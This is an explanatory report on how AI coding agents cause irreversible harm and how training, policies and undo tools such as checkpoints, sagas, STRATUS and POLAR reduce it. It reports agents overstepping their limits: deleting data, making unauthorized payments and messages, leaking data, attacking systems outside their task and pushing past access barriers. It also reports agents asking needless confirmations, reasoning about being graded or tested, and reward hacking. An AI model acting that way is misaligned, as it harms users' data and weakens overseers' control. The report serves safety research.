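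The first remedy was a change in the prompt, only days after OpenAI had removed cautious prompting from the same model. Any link between that removal and the deletions is conjecture. The removal probably didn't cause most of them, since a warning about users' data would probably not have prevented the mix-up over `$HOME`. Training could have helped by teaching the model narrow habits, such as never using a system variable's name for a temporary folder.

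The next major system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), describes in more detail how the company now trains models to act carefully, but does not link this training to the deletions. OpenAI trained the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a written policy on when it must get the user's approval, such as before certain purchases or messages. OpenAI tested the model in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but every task could be completed safely.

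| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

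Astra seems to have already learned most of the policy, because showing it the policy made little further difference. Showing Sol the policy cut unauthorized transactions by four-fifths and reduced observed destructive actions to zero, which suggests that Sol could already recognize many of these situations but needed a reason to act accordingly. Tang and colleagues found that safety guidelines had a similar effect on older models.

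The table also shows that payments, messages and leaks, which often can't be undone, were far more common than destructive actions, so counting only deletions would miss many irreversible actions. With the policy in place, neither model destroyed anything, but both still sent unauthorized messages and leaked data.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the workplace tasks each model finished, so some of Astra's safety could come from stopping early. Finding no destructive actions is also weaker evidence of safety when there are fewer runs. After 500 runs without one, the true rate could still be about 0.6%.

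Astra also did better in replays of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. The monitor flagged 34 of its runs for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so suspicion of a test that was visible in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

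### Principles in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI also write down how they want their models to behave. Both documents mention irreversible effects but address them differently.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes in autonomous work can spread before anyone notices them. Anthropic thinks waiting for a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. During the rest of a long task, Claude should try to avoid delays, for example by making its choices visible and easy to reverse while it keeps working. Anthropic also includes reversibility among the factors that determine how much weight a potential harm deserves.

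OpenAI's Model Spec offers something closer to a procedure for handling side effects. Before acting, the model should consider whether a step could have effects that are hard to reverse and that the people concerned might object to. If so, it should check with the user. The Model Spec also recommends reducing such effects in advance, for instance by saving a copy of a file before editing it. The copy can make an otherwise irreversible edit reversible.

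Neither company sets a numerical threshold, and one would be of little use without an estimate of the risk. Both leave the model to recognize when a particular deletion is dangerous, which is the hardest step. The agent that unpacked an old state file and then ran `terraform destroy` could have accepted everything in either document and still failed to recognize the danger.

### Do reasons carry over better than cases?

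A developer can train a model on many examples of the right action, and can also teach it why the action is right. Teaching the reasons as well is a more promising way to prevent data loss than using examples alone, because no set of examples can cover every tool that deletes something.

The best evidence comes from experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. Training a model on cases resembling a particular test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior. When they instead trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike acting in those scenarios. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

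This fits the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, which improved on one kind of overwriting but not on a closely related kind. It doesn't show that a model trained on reasons would destroy less data. The misbehavior that Kutasov and colleagues reduced came from bad choices in dilemmas, while several of the worst deletions came from a wrong file path and involved no dilemma. Training on advice about ethics also differs from training on cases in its subject and the role the model plays, as well as in giving reasons.

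OpenAI now does something similar. It has Astra work through many varied examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply, including what common sense looks like for an agent. The aim is to build judgment that extends to new situations, and some evidence suggests that it does. OpenAI deliberately made it possible for agents in very hard hacking exercises to steal the answer from a system they should not attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI had built no training tasks of this kind, although it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere.

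The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result with different exercises. In its simulations, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly prohibited this, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs more likely to produce such behavior, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often crossed them. Its judgment had generalized enough for it to consider those limits, but an explicit prohibition did more to keep it within them. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation, so the institute can't yet tell how it would behave in a real situation of this kind.

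### How ordinary training can teach the wrong lesson

Only a small part of a coding model's training is meant to teach caution. Most of its RL trains it to complete tasks, and three features of those tasks could teach it that destructive actions have little consequence, though the evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

Developers usually run training tasks in disposable copies of a computer, so a model that wipes and rebuilds one destroys nothing anyone will need. Nobody else works in these environments, so when a file changes unexpectedly, the cause is nearly always the agent's own mistake or a fault. That could explain why Codex models became destructive when they encountered a user's edits, and adding a simulated user to training is a sensible correction. This explanation is conjecture, however, because the models were also trained on years of advice to reset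 when a merge goes wrong, and no published experiment separates the two influences.

Rewarding only success adds to the problem. If the grader only runs the project's tests, an agent that destroys the user's notes and then passes the tests gets the same reward as a careful one. There is direct evidence from a related case, the Anthropic training tasks that accidentally rewarded password guessing. A similar accident with deletion is plausible, though no developer has described one.

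Developers reward agents for persisting after a setback because long tasks require it, but the same habit can lead an agent to treat a warning as one more setback. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training was complete, agents ran into barriers at work, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to get the task done in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but the results are good evidence that models can become too persistent and that a developer can reduce that persistence. The link to data loss rests mainly on OpenAI's suspicion that persistence explains part of Sol's bad behavior in coding tasks.

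A model that gets better at guessing which files a grader checks might learn to protect only those files. During Astra's training, as during Sol's, OpenAI saw a slight increase in reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored. Nobody has shown that models protect user data selectively in this way, but a developer could test for it by hiding some valuable files where the model wouldn't expect a check.

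### Asking too often and giving up

Training that only punishes destructive actions encourages an agent to be safe but useless, because the agent can avoid penalties by asking about every step or abandoning the task.

OpenAI's confirmation test measures whether a model asks for confirmation when it should. Until early 2026, the company trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Since GPT-5.4, it has trained models to follow whatever policy their instructions contain, so that it can change the rules quickly and developers can adjust them. Scores on general confirmations have hardly changed. GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored 0.94, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93. OpenAI doesn't mention any deduction for unnecessary questions, and without one, a model that asked before every click would score very well.

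OpenAI does track unnecessary requests for confirmation in its checks of ordinary chat traffic, and classifies them as deceptive behavior, alongside things like false claims about using a tool. That seems an odd way to classify excessive caution, unless the model is asking in order to avoid doing the work.

More careful models do seem to ask more questions. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. It may therefore stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Unclear guidance in a project's instruction files can have the same effect.

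The guide offers instructions that developers can paste in to counter this. One tells the model to resolve merge conflicts, create separate working copies and prepare draft changes without asking, unless a step is "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another tells it that it needs no permission for reversible tasks and should do all the preparation before asking, so that the user approves a finished proposal. Reversibility is the right test for when to ask, because an agent that can undo a step has little reason to interrupt anyone about it.

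The word "clearly" is a weakness because the commands in the worst incidents were destructive in ways that weren't clear to the agent at the time. Under this wording, an agent that is in doubt should carry on. A safer version would have the agent first check whether the command is destructive, and ask only if it can't tell. The same guide also discourages warnings about hypothetical risks, which could suppress the one warning that would have made a user check the path.

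Quitting can be the right choice when an agent can neither find a safe way forward nor reach anyone. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, published in October 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested quitting with 12 models in ToolEmu, the simulated tool environment that Tang and colleagues also used. Explicit instructions to quit when they weren't confident of acting safely raised the agents' average safety score by 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their average helpfulness score by only 0.03 points.

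That is a very good trade-off, but ToolEmu's tasks offer many chances to make risky mistakes, so quitting is often correct there. In everyday coding work, where nearly every step is harmless, the same instruction might have a much larger downside. The study changed only the prompt, so it shows that models can use an option to quit, but not whether RL would teach them to use it selectively. Some tasks also have no safe point at which to quit. An agent that gives up halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or undone the move.

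### What a better reward would need

To teach an agent to weigh loss, a reward would have to make it investigate before it destroys something, and then act on what it finds. An invented example shows why the rewards described so far don't do this. In the example, a project is broken, and its folder contains the user's unfinished work. Wiping the folder and starting again fixes the fault 95% of the time, while a careful repair succeeds 80% of the time. A good backup of the work exists in half of the training runs. A working project earns one point. The table gives the average score for each habit, ignoring the few seconds that a check takes.

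| The agent's habit | Success only | Success, minus 1 for overwriting the user's work | Success, minus 1 only if nobody can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wipe | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Always repair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Look for a backup, and wipe only if there is one | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reward for success only, the agent learns to wipe the folder. With a penalty for any overwriting, it learns to repair every time, which is safe but never requires it to learn anything about the folder. Only the last reward, which penalizes permanent loss, makes looking for a backup the best choice. The penalty can be small. In the example, looking beats wiping once the penalty exceeds 0.15 points. In practice, the penalty should grow with the value of the lost data, or the agent will be as careful with a scratch file as with a customer database.

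The example works only if some runs have a backup and others don't. An agent that always repaired would do as well as one that checked for a backup if no run had one, and so would an agent that always wiped the data if every run had one. Training tasks would therefore need versions that look the same at first glance but differ in what can be restored. In some, the backup should be on the same volume as the data and be lost with it, or be three months old. The tasks should cover databases, cloud storage and messages as well as Git, because protection of user edits transferred poorly even between two tests in the same kind of folder.

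The developer also has to make sure that training detects the damage. A run that ends when the tests pass may end before anyone notices a missing file. The simulated user could return later and ask for the file, or the training system could compare everything on the machine with a record made at the start. The system could also move the clock past the expiry date of Git's reflog entries, so that a loss that was repairable at first becomes permanent. The penalty should then depend on what is still missing at the end. An agent that admits a mistake at once would score better than one that hides it, because the user would still have time to recover the data.

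Scoring the final state also avoids basing the reward on the agent's written reasoning, which could teach the model to express concern and then delete the folder anyway, or to stop mentioning the danger. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, but it found that Astra's written reasoning is still less useful to monitors than that of earlier models.

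Rare losses are hard to learn from. If 1% of attempts end in a permanent loss and the model learns from batches of 64 attempts, more than half of the batches contain no such loss. A developer can make dangerous situations more common in training than in real use, but the agent may then learn to expect disaster everywhere. Training therefore also has to include harmless situations that look dangerous, and give the agent full credit for continuing its work in them.

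Finally, the reward must include credit for finishing the task and a penalty for interrupting the user. Suppose that in the same example the agent cannot find out whether a backup exists, but the user knows. Asking and then choosing the better fix is worth 0.875 points before the penalty, and repairing without asking is worth 0.80, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.075 points. An agent trained with no penalty will ask constantly, but if the penalty is too high it will never ask, even about the only copy of something.

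## Checkpoints, backups and undo

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes delete the wrong folder. Instead of improving the agent's judgment, developers can change its environment so that somebody can reverse the mistake. File snapshots, delayed deletion and database rollback all help. In one test, an agent that could undo its failed repairs solved three times as many problems as one that couldn't. But the rewind functions of several coding tools don't undo changes made by shell commands, and restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

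### What rewind tools record

A checkpoint is a copy of a system's state, saved before an action so that the system can return to it. In coding tools, it usually contains the project files and the conversation with the agent, and users restore it with a command often called "rewind".

According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Claude Code's checkpoints track changes that the agent makes with its file tools (Write, Edit and NotebookEdit), but a rewind cannot undo changes made by shell commands. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes the same gap in the code editor VS Code, whose list of pending agent edits omits changes made by terminal commands or scripts.

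The likely reason is that a call to a file tool names the file, so the harness can copy it first. A shell command such as `python cleanup.py` could change any file on the machine, and the harness can't determine which from the command's text. Rewind can therefore undo small edits, the mildest kind of recovery action, but not drastic ones such as `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd`, `rm -rf` and `terraform destroy`, which are all shell commands.

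Tabnine's coding assistant has the same gap. It also creates no checkpoints in the mode that runs every command without approval, so users have no saved copies from the sessions in which nobody is checking the commands.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, restores much more. According to GitHub, a rewind returns the project to the recorded commit and branch, restores the old versions of changed files, and deletes files created since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks them. This reverses the effects of shell commands in the workspace, but GitHub warns that it also reverts the user's own edits. If a user creates `rates.csv` while the agent is working, rewinding to an earlier snapshot deletes it.

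A narrow rewind misses the agent's worst damage, but widening it can destroy work the user has done since. File-recovery tests by Waghmare and Sufi suggest that it is safer to reverse only the agent's changes, and to stop if someone has since edited the same lines.

A rewind can also reverse the conversation but fail to restore the files, which leaves the agent with no memory of changes that are still on the disk. Kilo, another coding tool, shows a warning when this happens.

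### Delayed deletion and dry runs

Soft deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's 48-hour delay, which now also applies to deletions by agents, is an example. The period has to be longer than people take to notice a mistake, and it varies widely. Gmail lets users recall an email for 30 seconds, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days, as the blogger miclchen notes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*

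Soft-deleted data still takes up space. A service that deletes 100 gigabytes a day and keeps the deleted data for 30 days stores an extra 3 terabytes. Soft deletion also doesn't help an agent that needs to free disk space, because moving a folder to the trash on the same disk frees nothing. The agent's obvious next step is to empty the trash, which makes the deletion permanent.

A dry run, such as `git clean -n` or `terraform plan -destroy`, lists what a command would delete without deleting it. This makes a mistake easier to recognize, but prevents it only if the agent or a person reads the list and sees that something on it matters.

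The equivalent for messages is a draft. miclchen proposes software that sits between agents and the services they use. It would let harmless actions through, hold emails and calendar invitations for review in batches, and block permanent deletions until a person approves them. miclchen estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. Waiting for review can be unacceptable in an emergency. An agent may also write a follow-up to an email that is still in the queue because it believes the email was sent.

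### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent can open a transaction, change 10,000 rows, check the result, and cancel all the changes with `ROLLBACK` if it looks wrong. Until the transaction ends, however, other users may have to wait for the changed rows, so an agent shouldn't keep it open for an hour while it thinks.

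A transaction also covers only one database. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single agent task may edit files, add database rows, change settings and call a web service. Each of these systems keeps versions in its own way or not at all. Researchers have studied coordinated rollback in databases and cloud applications, but not across such a mix of systems. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with each change. Software could then reverse all of one task's changes and leave other agents' work alone.

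Long tasks often use a saga instead, a method that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. The designer divides the task into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each step *T* with a compensating action *C*. If step 4 fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

T₁, T₂, T₃, (T₄ fails), C₃, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent has booked a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel and a train to Cologne, but finds no hotel in Cologne. It cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. This reverse sequence matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has created a customer account and placed an order in it should cancel the order before it deletes the account.

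Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can see and act on it before the agent reverses it. Compensating for a step also doesn't return everything to its original state. For example, a traveler may still have to pay cancellation fees after the agent cancels a booking.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. The system keeps a permanent log outside the models' context. The log records what each agent did, how to compensate for it, and which later steps depend on it. When something fails, the system uses those dependencies to work out which compensations to run.

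Chang and Geng compared the system with four models on scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, friends had to reach a wedding in time for photographs, and at 1:00 p.m. an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek-R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport shortly after 1:00, although he had arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan. The log is meant to prevent this kind of error. But they present four case studies without success rates, and the models only wrote schedules. The results don't show how well compensation works when an agent has made real bookings.

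### STRATUS: keeping only changes that do no harm

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services and undoes any repair that makes things worse. It measures the severity of a failure as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

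1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs its commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

Severity may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, taking a service offline raises severity from 15 to 22, and a patch then lowers it to 11. STRATUS keeps the changes because severity ends lower than it started. If a faulty patch instead leaves severity at 30, the undo agent returns the system to its original state, where severity was 15.

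STRATUS rejects any command that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also instructs the agent to dry-run commands where possible.

Chen and colleagues prove that no completed transaction leaves the severity higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that exact undo remains difficult where applications keep their own state or interact with outside systems.

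The severity score also misses damage that triggers no alert. For example, if an agent deletes an archive that no running service reads, the rule keeps the change. STRATUS relies on a separate ban on destructive commands to prevent such deletions, but the ban may not cover every destructive command.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 simulated failures from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

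| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Nearly all the benefit of retrying came from undo, because without it each new attempt began in whatever state the last one had left. The test had only 13 problems, but a difference of six is still large. The best competing agent solved 46.2%.

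A second benchmark, ITBench, provides weaker evidence. STRATUS solved 50.0% of the 18 ITBench problems, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of the problems, STRATUS exploited the fact that restarting a program cleared the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real fault.

With newer models, the advantage is much less clear. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems, three times each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures and Claude Code 75.6%, a difference of about eight runs out of 270. Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's result to undo and retry, but they didn't test STRATUS without undo.

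When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated faults, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code reached 76.3%. They found that all the agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they saw. STRATUS may also have dropped because a passing fault can raise the severity score just as the system is deciding whether to keep a good repair.

### POLAR: planning the recovery first

STRATUS decides whether to undo a change after making it. POLAR, the reversibility check by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo a call before approving it, so a person can inspect the proposed recovery before the call runs. Kang and colleagues caution that this recovery is only a hypothesis, because POLAR neither simulates the state after the call nor tests the recovery.

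Where POLAR improved results, its search for a recovery may not be the reason, because refusing almost every change helped a weak agent about as much. On airline tasks, the full system raised the reward of the small model Qwen3-8B by 0.080 points, and a reduced version raised it by 0.087. The reduced version accepted only exact inverses, and the airline tools have none, so it refused nearly every change.

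Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions. It raised the reward in seven of the 18 combinations of model and domain, compared with eight for POLAR.

### A schema change, 400 emails and a restore

A longer example shows what a checkpoint can miss. A shop asks an agent to split the `name` column in its customer database into first and last names, then email its 400 customers to ask them to check the result.

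- At 10:00, the harness saves a checkpoint.
- At 10:05, the agent writes and runs a script that adds two columns, fills them, and drops `name`.
- At 10:10, it emails the customers. In the next 20 minutes, 30 of them correct their names and 12 place orders.
- At 10:30, the invoicing program crashes because it still needs `name`, and the agent restores the checkpoint.

The outcome depends on whether the checkpoint includes the database.

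| What has changed since 10:00 | After restoring files and conversation | After restoring the database too |
|---|---|---|
| The script | Removed | Removed |
| The `name` column | Still missing | Back |
| 30 corrections and 12 orders | Kept | Lost |
| 400 emails | Still in customers' inboxes | Still in customers' inboxes |
| The agent's record of what it did | Gone | Gone |

In the first case, invoicing still doesn't work, and the agent finds a database that doesn't match the code. It has no record of causing the mismatch, so it may conclude that the database is corrupt and try something more drastic.

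In the second case, everything looks as it did at 10:00, except that 12 orders have disappeared. The agent's instructions still include emailing the customers. The agent redoes the change, more successfully this time, and sends all 400 emails again, because nothing in its context suggests that it has done this before.

The cause is a mismatch between the agent's memory and the world. Zhai and colleagues point out that a system can always roll back an agent's memory by truncating its context, but can only partly roll back the world. After a restore, the agent may know less about the world than it did before.

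*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent repeats a payment after being restored to an earlier checkpoint. Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, made a transfer at a simulated bank and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It paid again in all ten trials, but never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. The bank would have rejected a second request with the same reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number. The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an external action would happen exactly once.

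Agents can repeat an action even without a restore. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a connection that drops after a server has carried out a request but before it confirms the request, so the agent sees only an error. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the connection dropped, they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Two commercial models showed a similar gap. When the Llama agents simply retried, they duplicated the action in 53.3% of trials.

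The usual defense against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three of 12 workflows whose servers checked them. Most of the other servers ignored the keys, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45.4%.

In the shop example, the harness could record each email in a log that a restore doesn't touch, under a key made from the task name and the customer's number. It would then block the second round of emails even if the email service didn't check keys. The key shouldn't depend on the text of the email, because the restored agent will probably word it differently.

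Zheng and colleagues propose a log of this kind in which another model compares each new action with earlier ones. If the new action has the same purpose as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If they differ in something important, such as the recipient, the system blocks the new action until someone explicitly chooses a new course. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet built or tested the system.

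The agent could avoid most of the trouble by keeping `name` for a few weeks after adding the new columns, so that undoing the change would not affect any orders, and by holding the emails as drafts until invoicing had run successfully. But whoever plans this has to recognize that sending the emails is the step nobody can undo.

### Can undo replace recognition?

If people could reverse every action, an agent wouldn't need to know which ones are dangerous. Nearly every action can be reversed when an agent works alone on a disposable copy of a project. In other settings, an agent's actions can have effects that restoring a saved copy won't undo, and the saved copies themselves may be at risk.

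One command can delete both the data and its backups, as happened at PocketOS. An agent with the user's permissions can usually delete whatever the user can, including checkpoints on the same machine. It can delete backups without intending to. At DataTalks.Club, `terraform destroy` removed the automated snapshots along with the database. An agent trying to free space on a full disk may well delete large, old snapshots. It is safer to keep the copies under a separate account, where the agent can add new ones but not delete any.

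Restoring a shared system can also erase other people's later work, like the 12 orders. The survey by Zheng and colleagues includes a complaint that undoing one agent's work in the code editor Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

Storage space also limits what a system can save. If a project takes up 2 gigabytes and an agent runs 300 commands, saving a full copy before each one takes 600 gigabytes. Saving only the files that change might take 1 or 2 gigabytes. For a 500-gigabyte database, a log of changes takes far less space than repeated copies. Someone still has to decide what to save and for how long, which requires knowing what would be hard to replace.

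Undo therefore shifts much of the work of recognizing irreversible actions from the agent to the people who design its tools. STRATUS relies on rules its developers had to write for destructive commands, and POLAR needs a person to describe how each tool can be reversed. This is an improvement, because designers can take their time and an agent in the middle of a repair often doesn't. But the agent still has to know whether the available undo covers its next command, since some commands, such as `rm -rf` in Claude Code, aren't covered.

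### Does undo encourage carelessness?

People may take more risks when they believe they can undo the result. miclchen expects users to give agents wider access if the agents save every email as a draft instead of sending it, and considers this a benefit because many people now withhold useful access. Wider access is reasonable if someone reviews the drafts, but dangerous if users trust an undo that covers less than they think. For example, someone who sees a rewind button might let the agent run any shell command, assuming it can all be undone.

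miclchen offers no data on this, but cites an Anthropic study in which experienced users moved from approving individual actions towards watching and intervening. They may simply have come to trust the agent, so the study doesn't show that undo made them less careful.

The closest evidence on whether undo makes agents less careful comes from STRATUS. With undo available, the agent retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. It attempted more changes because Chen and colleagues designed it to. They didn't test whether it planned each attempt less carefully because it could undo the result.

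The matched-backup experiment could answer this with one more condition. Some agents would have a checkpoint that covers the folder they might delete, some would have one that doesn't cover it, and the rest would have no checkpoint. If agents deleted the folder more often when the checkpoint covered it than when they had none, they would be using the protection sensibly. If they also deleted it more often when the checkpoint didn't cover it, the mere presence of a checkpoint would have made them careless. A similar test for users could show a rewind button to some of them and count how many risky commands each group approved without checking.
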